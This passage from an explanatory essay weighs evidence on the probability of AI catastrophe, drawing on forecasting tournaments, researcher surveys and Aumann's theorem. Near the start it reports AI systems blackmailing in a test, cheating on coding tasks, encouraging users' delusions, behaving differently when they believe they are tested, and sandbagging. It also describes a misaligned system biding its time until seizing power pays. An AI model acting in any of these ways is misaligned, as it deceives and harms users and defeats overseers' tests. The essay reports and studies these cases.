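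The comparison leaves out why people trust the colleague. They know a lot about humans, few of whom are poisoners, and nobody trained her to bring cookies until she did it reliably. Friendly behaviour is evidence against the theory of alien goals only to the extent that the theory makes such behaviour unlikely. Suppose a listener gives the theory a 50% chance, and the alternative, that training makes AI systems as nice as they look, makes friendly chatbots 95% likely. If the theory makes them 80% likely, seeing them lowers her credence in it from 50% to 46%. If the theory makes them only 20% likely, her credence falls to 17%.

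Yudkowsky and Soares have to choose one of these figures and keep to it. In their online appendix they list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say their theory predicts. For example, one AI system resorted to blackmail in a test, another regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots encouraged users' delusions. If such behaviour supports the theory, its absence would have counted against the theory, just as Carlsmith couldn't treat the superforecasters as evidence in one direction only. Barnett and colleagues add that blackmail and cheating are familiar human vices, which suggests that AI systems learn human drives from human writing. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI systems will have alien goals, but a superintelligence with the drives of a bad human would also be dangerous.

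The book's defenders also argue that a hypothesis can be true and still predict very little early evidence. Commenting on the review by Bentham's Bulldog, one of them imagined someone who claimed, before the invention of the telescope, that other planets have moons. The lack of evidence was no reason to think the claim false, since nobody could have seen the moons even if they existed. A listener could still disbelieve it because it seemed improbable to begin with. The same defender conceded that it would be fair to criticise a theory that had predicted obvious malice in today's systems. Another reader answered that a person who guessed right about the moons would have been lucky, and that the lack of convincing evidence in a whole book by the leading advocates is itself a reason for doubt.

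The moons example shows that a missing test doesn't refute a theory. But it doesn't justify 99% confidence, because the person who made the claim about moons had no right to be that sure before the telescope. If the theory of alien goals predicts little that anyone can observe yet, then observation can't have made it nearly certain, and its defenders must rely on the theoretical argument alone.

Some of Barnett and colleagues' objections to that argument have nothing to do with modesty. Evolution can shape a creature's behaviour only through its genes, which hold none of what it learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think this makes the result more predictable, just as we can predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will probably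 think so too. They also reject the idea that engineers get only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but too weak to conquer the world, and where people can find and correct their faults.

Carlsmith's report contains a reply to the last point. He also expects accidents and corrections along the way, but notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well long after its release, until seizing power is worth the risk. In that case, tests in the middle range would catch only the systems that misbehave early. In answering another critic, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems behaved differently when they believed they were being tested, and in which a system pretended to be less capable than it was. These results are some evidence that tests can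 mislead. They also show that the theory can make observable predictions about present systems, which is what Barnett and colleagues asked for.

### Which arguments people find

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has pointed to a bias in the search for arguments. People who worry about AI have put much more effort into finding reasons for worry than anyone has into finding reasons against it. Suppose 20 good arguments exist on each side, and researchers have found 16 for danger and 4 for safety. A newcomer who reads them all will see a case for danger that looks four times as strong as the case for safety, although the two are equal.

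Carlsmith had a similar concern about himself. The people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues, whom he described as "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He added that the same was true of someone who had chosen to write such a report.

A biased search for arguments is a good reason to ignore how many each side has. It is a weaker reason to reject any particular argument, since a person can check whether the third premise follows from the evidence without knowing who thought of it. But she can't check the argument against objections that nobody has looked for, so she should trust it somewhat less than its survival so far suggests, which moves her toward her fallback under the rule for doubting one's own argument. The search can also be biased against the case for alarm. Yudkowsky's motivated sceptic searches for extra stages, and Barnett and colleagues, who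 sell tools to AI developers, have a business reason to look for faults in the case.

One way to measure the bias is to show the arguments to people who weren't selected for being worried about AI. The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report gave an estimate one fifth as high as his original figure. We would expect this gap if his circle had inflated his figure, but also if the superforecasters had thought about the question for less time than he had.

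## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Leila has so far appealed to experts, and Ruth can answer that people who build AI systems have no special skill at predicting what the systems will do to the world. Superforecasters are a better group for Leila to cite. They earned that title in tournaments on questions such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would stand, and their accuracy on such questions has lasted. Leila's new argument is:

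1. Superforecasters have predicted better than other people on questions whose answers we now know.
2. *Unstated:* the skill behind that record also works on the question of AI catastrophe.
3. Superforecasters think an AI catastrophe very unlikely.
4. Therefore a catastrophe is less likely than Ruth thinks.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from consistency. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that he wishes people who deny the moon landings would ignore their own reasoning and trust the experts, and that it seemed hypocritical to make an exception for himself when he disagreed with experts.

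The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn what superforecasters think about such dangers. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

### Scoring forecasts about 2100

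Karger described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each had both superforecasters and experts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words explaining them. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

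Paying people for accuracy is simple when the answer will arrive soon. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A common example penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of

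0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²,

which is smallest when p = 0.3. She can only lose by exaggerating in either direction.

This doesn't work for extinction by 2100. Nobody could collect a reward for predicting it correctly, and a few dollars in 2100 motivate nobody now. As Alexander pointed out, survival would also be very weak evidence about which forecast to trust. Someone who trusted forecasts of 3% and 0.38% equally should raise her trust in the lower one from 50% to 50.7% if humanity survives to 2100.

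The organisers therefore asked participants for their own beliefs without any reward, and also paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on short-range questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid for matching a group of superforecasters did about as well as people paid for being right, and both did better than people with no incentive. But matching a group brings people closer to the truth only if the group tends to be right, so using the method for AI catastrophe means assuming line 2 of Leila's argument.

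The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. Leila can take this as modest support, since a person who understands her opponents has probably listened to them, but it doesn't show that the opponents were right.

### What the two groups predicted

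The organisers asked about two sizes of disaster. A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
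| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in those subjects. Neither definition covers a world in which most people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems. If that is what Ruth fears, a superforecaster could agree with her and still answer 0.38%.

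The two groups agreed about asteroids, solar flares and other natural dangers, for which there is a long record to work from, so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything. However, participants who gave a high probability to an AI disaster also tended to give high probabilities to nuclear and biological disasters. Karger suspects that these people share a belief about how fragile the world is, but he doesn't think we can tell from the data whether that belief is correct or a matter of temperament.

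The groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its effects. The superforecasters expected a system with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2060, and the experts expected one by 2046. But the experts gave a 25% chance that annual growth in the world economy would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The less worried participants were more confident that progress would slow, that researchers would solve alignment and that people would decline to use dangerous systems. In a later survey, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the experts' figure, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap.

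In the private forecasts at the start, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Over four months of discussion, the difference fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The change is hard to interpret because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that the dropouts would have changed their forecasts much.

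Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It would be less puzzling if they had been looking for support for their existing views, which is easier when events won't prove them wrong for decades. As evidence for this explanation, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were. That is a reason to trust the most worried participants somewhat less, but a superforecaster who is too complacent about 2100 won't be proved wrong for decades either.

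One possible explanation for the stalemate was that people had spread their attention over too many questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants' views hardly converged, although they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and Karger thought they largely understood one another's arguments by the end.

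They also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and could change their minds. The best one would have narrowed the initial gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, would conclude that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and resist being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if there is no such finding, so they expected to learn almost nothing by waiting.

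The sceptics were more worried about the distant future. Karger reports that they gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction or kill at least half of humanity and greatly reduce well-being. A sceptic whose 0.1% estimate Leila cites may therefore think the danger is real but slow to arrive.

### Who took part and how the organisers asked

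Karger calls his experts a convenience sample. The organisers wrote to universities, companies, think tanks and their own contacts, about 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI risk a priority, so this probably raised the experts' estimates of that risk.

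Other effects work in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on preventing disasters to spend months on a forecasting tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did sign up may have been more worried than those who didn't. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

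Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster and one of the more worried participants, doubted how much the experts knew. In an account that Alexander quotes, he says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so his account is weak evidence about the rest.

The wording of the questions may matter more than the choice of participants. When the organisers asked several hundred members of the public about the same dangers, the medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The organisers then asked the same people again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median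 for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The likely explanation is anchoring, in which numbers people have just seen influence their answers. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% feels like the natural way to say "very unlikely". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the danger was as small as the scale allowed.

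Leila could conclude that even 0.38% is mostly an effect of the percentage scale. However, the superforecasters and the experts agreed on a 0.004% (1 in 25,000) chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone. That is 600 times higher than the lower estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes. Examples can also make a low guess more accurate. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

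The organisers didn't try the new wording on the tournament's participants. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since superforecasters handle probabilities well and the experts had already formed considered views. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than the public's would still matter. Even a tenfold reduction would take the superforecasters' figure from 0.38% to 0.038%. The experiment is a reason to distrust the exact size of any small probability of doom, but it doesn't show what the right size is.

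### The 38 questions that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of existing trends. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

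The four AI results surprised both groups. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
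| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster general progress in AI would explain all of them. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If we count them as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, which is still useful evidence about who understood the pace of AI.

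The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the superforecasters' error was again smaller. The superforecasters had expected slower change than the experts in both green technology and AI, which made them more accurate about green technology and less accurate about AI. A general suspicion of hype would produce this pattern, but it would support a low p(doom) only if it were justified for AI in particular.

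The institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy and compared their views on long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so they support neither Leila, who might hope that the most accurate participants were the least worried about extinction, nor Ruth, who might hope that they were the most worried.

Karger had expected this a year earlier. When he compared the third of participants who were most concerned about AI with the third who were least concerned, their short-term forecasts hardly differed, so the results could do little to show which group to trust. Suppose the worried participants gave a 22% chance that AI would reach some benchmark score and the unworried gave 18%. If AI reaches the score, an observer who began with equal trust in both groups should raise their trust in the worried group only from 50% to 55%.

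More questions can be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will be better evidence about timelines than about danger, since someone can expect AGI soon and also expect people to control it.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Each month, the institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and specialists in AI policy. This group is broader than the tournament's experts, but its makeup also depends on who agrees to take part.

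In the panel's first results, the institute mistakenly wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. We can't convert that share into a probability without knowing how sure the experts were.

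The experts on the panel also disagreed widely. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famously hard problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%.

By the spring of 2026 the panel expected AI to be more important than it had before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, as they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median superforecaster now expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters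 had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, so their larger revision is to their credit, and the 2022 views Leila cites no longer quite match their current ones.

AI came close to one of the new forecasts within weeks. The survey asked about the longest software tasks an AI model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts and superforecasters expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

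Other forecasters revised their views in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November 2026 its forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development a great deal. Nextgov/FCW reported in the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

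Such revisions are evidence about catastrophe only if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. The panel's experts think that it does. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
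|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who accepts both figures for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress a probability r and slow progress the rest, should put the chance of catastrophe at (2 + 8r)%. Moving r from 0.25 to 0.75 raises that chance from 4% to 8%. The experts who explained their figures agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one.

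The panel also considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't always give low numbers. The panel's figures for the largest disasters by 2050 are in line with those of the AI forecasters in Harford's article, but this agreement is weak confirmation if the AI forecasters learned from what people had written.

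### When a record carries over

A meteorologist with an excellent record on tomorrow's rain deserves trust about rain next week, and some trust about next month. Her record is much weaker grounds for trusting her about the sea level in 2100, because she earned it using other kinds of evidence and could quickly discover her errors. The same consideration applies to line 2 of Leila's argument, since a record in one domain is a reason to defer in another to the extent that success in both depends on the same skill.

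Superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger adds that most of the research on good forecasting concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%. Almost nobody has tested whether people can tell 1% from one in a million, because either way the event usually doesn't happen. The institute can study this with dangers whose frequencies are known, such as lightning, and Karger hopes to work up from those to harder questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the organisers' own proposal, had said that existential risks would require a new generation of tournaments.

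Ruth shouldn't ignore the superforecasters, though, because their record is relevant to parts of her prediction. Whether governments would restrict a dangerous technology after an accident is a political question, much like those superforecasters became known for forecasting well. Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who rated his premises was about whether people would stop misaligned systems. Leila has a reasonable case for deference on that point, at least for the next few years. The 2022 forecasts count against deference on the pace of AI progress, since both groups underestimated it and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Neither group has a record on whether training will give AI systems dangerous goals.

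Leila also has to say which proven forecasters she means. Alexander had singled out some forecasters for strong results in his own contests, including the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that both gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that many of these people belong to the same community. Still, forecasters with good records on short-term questions can be much more worried than an estimate of 0.38% implies.

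Alexander deferred partially to the forecasters. The tournament's results persuaded him to lower his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He stopped there because McCluskey's account suggested that the superforecasters had relied on arguments he had already heard and rejected. This reason was also the weakest of those Carlsmith gave for not changing his view much.

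The rule for doubting one's own argument shows how much trust his revision implies. Suppose that the superforecasters' record either carries over completely, so that he should adopt their 0.38%, or doesn't carry over at all, so that he should keep his 33%. If t is the chance that it carries over, his credence should be

0.0038t + 0.33(1 − t).

The result is between 20% and 25% only if t is roughly between 0.25 and 0.4. Even if he were 90% sure that the record carries over, his estimate would be about 3.6%, nearly ten times the superforecasters' figure. He would need to be almost certain of line 2 to adopt their number, and the 2025 results don't justify that certainty.

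Alexander noted that the tournament's participants hadn't deferred either. The experts had listened to proven forecasters for months and the superforecasters had listened to specialists, but each group more or less kept its own view.

Someone who has to act can sometimes avoid choosing between the two groups' forecasts. Karger advises checking whether the decision changes depending on which group's figure is used. A precaution against extinction that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1% is worth taking at either 0.38% or 3%, while one that needs a probability above 1% is worth taking only at the experts' 3%. Both groups gave the largest share to AI when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various existential risks.

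## Surveys of AI researchers who disagree

The experts in the tournament had volunteered, and some came through the organisers' own contacts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. These surveys give Leila a larger and less hand-picked group.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts collected its latest survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

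The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, the 25th percentile was 1%, the 75th was 25%, and some answers were as high as 100%. The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%.

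Earlier surveys gave lower medians. The median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and 2% in a 2019 survey by another team, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that used the current wording. The rise to 10% a year later overstates the change in opinion, because people answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

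Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't answer, and the figures are too high if those who did were unusually worried. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace (2025) says this bias is probably small. In 2023 her team kept the topic out of the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. Even a large bias would leave a substantial figure. At least 75% of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of 1% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25), or 60%, of those invited, and the median for everyone invited would still be at least 1%. It would fall below 1% only if they were more than three times as likely to respond.

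Self-selection can be much stronger than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band.

The survey also missed some of the best-informed people. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Some of them have given their views in interviews with Palisade Research, a nonprofit. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits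 that they aren't representative.

The answers also depended on wording. In 2023 Grace's team asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome can't be more probable, since it is only one way for the first to happen, yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the first. Similarly, the 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. These answers suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast, which weakens both Leila's unstated premise that the experts' judgement on this question is more reliable than Ruth's and any case that Ruth might build on the 10%.

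News reports were often imprecise about what the survey had measured. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the headlines of January 2024, which all reported that researchers gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, so researchers presumably gave extinction alone a lower chance.

### What they disagree about

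Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of such disagreement in *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026). They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% of the pairs about jobs.

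The speakers on opposite sides disagreed about what will happen and why, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun argued that engineers have always found countermeasures to new technology, that personal AI assistants will block attacks by other AI systems, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

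Podcast guests aren't a sample of AI researchers, and human coders checked the language models' work for only thirty speakers. But the 22 people the Forecasting Research Institute brought together also disagreed mainly because they expected different things to happen. If the disagreement is about facts, evidence could in principle end it, and it makes sense to ask whether the people involved should already have moved closer to agreement.

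Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of all the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. A listener who hears only a probability estimate knows even less about the speaker's reasons.

### The same question for 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, sent the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

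Leila might want to count these as 241 more opinions. However, developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of what researchers said in earlier surveys. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk suspects that the true influence is greater. If n answers have errors that correlate with one another at ρ, they contain as much information as

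n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent ones, and with 0.1 they are worth about ten. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody yet knows the right answer. And if the models are only repeating the surveys, they add nothing to them.

Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence about the danger. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers, and a moderate figure is easy to defend. Kauk found that models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but did not give higher estimates. This could reflect better judgement or more shared training data.

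More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition. It may mean that better reasoning leads to more concern, or that larger models retain more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does, anyone who adds a chatbot's p(doom) to the experts' answers is probably counting some of the experts twice.

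### No consensus, or only a minority

People draw two opposite-looking conclusions from the researchers' answers, and both end in dismissal. According to one, the experts can't agree, so the whole matter can be ignored:

1. Researchers' estimates run from 0% to 100%.
2. *Unstated:* when experts disagree this much, an outsider can treat the danger as negligible.
3. Therefore an outsider can treat the danger from AI as negligible.

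Disagreement among experts about a danger doesn't justify treating it as negligible. If ten engineers inspected a lift and their estimates of the chance of the cable snapping that day ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%, the building's manager should still close the lift. Treating the danger from AI as negligible also means taking a side in the dispute, since at most a quarter of the 2024 survey respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

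Hanania's more modest premise is that people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there is none on AI. This is a fair reason to rely less on the experts but, like Tom's appeal to uncertainty, it doesn't provide an estimate to use instead.

One commenter on Hanania's article thought that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, since either is worth reducing a great deal. Another pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict AI, so their low estimates can't be an argument against restricting it.

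The rival conclusion is that the worriers are a minority, so their view deserves little weight. Whether they are a minority depends on who counts as worried:

| Meaning of "worried" | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Gives extinction or disempowerment at least 10% (AI Impacts, 2024) | 51% |
| Gives it at least 25% (AI Impacts, 2024) | 26% |
| Finds scenarios of powerful AI with badly set goals substantially or extremely concerning (AI Impacts, 2024) | 46% |
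| Names existential risk as the main concern, unprompted (a different survey of more than 4,000) | 3% |

Portfolio reports both the 46% and the 3%, and notes that they don't conflict, because someone can take an extreme danger seriously while worrying more about other things day to day. In a small October 2026 poll that used another definition, 30.4% of 103 researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll.

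Even if worried researchers are a minority, their opinions deserve some weight. Suppose nine researchers put the danger at 1% and one puts it at 50%, and a listener has no reason to trust any of them more than the others. The average is 5.9%, most of which comes from the one worried researcher. To get back to 1%, the listener has to give that researcher's opinion no weight. A rule that ignores minorities would also exclude the surveyed researchers who gave less than 1%, since they were a minority too. Applying the rule at both ends leaves the middle of the distribution, around 10%.

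A 10% chance is unlikely, so Leila's original premise that most experts think an AI catastrophe is unlikely is true. It gives Ruth a reason to lower her estimate from 90%, but no reason to stop worrying.

### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the most precise argument that people shouldn't just keep disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people start with the same prior and update it correctly on different private information, and their credences in some event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

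For the proof, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ruth and Leila. M covers several situations that Ruth could tell apart using her private information. Since her credence in the catastrophe D is common knowledge, it must be the same number, r, in each of those situations. P(D|M) is a weighted average of her credences across them, so P(D|M) = r. The same reasoning applies to Leila's credence l, so P(D|M) = l. They share a prior, so P(D|M) is the same for both, and r = l.

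In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same prior will come to agree if they take turns announcing their credences and revise them each time. Suppose Ruth and Leila both start at 50% and have independent evidence. Ruth's evidence favours catastrophe by 9 to 1, so she announces 90%. Leila can infer the strength of Ruth's evidence from that number. Her own evidence favours safety by 9 to 1, so the two cancel, she announces 50%, and Ruth agrees.

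People who reason this way can end up outside the range of their first opinions. Suppose that three colleagues each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on the basis of independent evidence. If they share a prior of 50%, each has found evidence of 9 to 1 against catastrophe. Their combined evidence is 729 to 1 against, and they should all move to 0.14%. If they share a prior of 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 11, and they should all move to 93%. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and colleagues studied such cases in 2016 and called the effect synergy. Identical survey answers therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the respondents' priors and how much of their evidence they share.

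Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that AI researchers should agree, because they don't meet its conditions. They start from different priors, as Garfinkel observed, they make mistakes in reasoning, and most of them don't know how the others answered. The theorem does imply that if two people know each other's estimates, trust each other to reason well and still disagree, they must have started from different priors.

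### Honest disagreement

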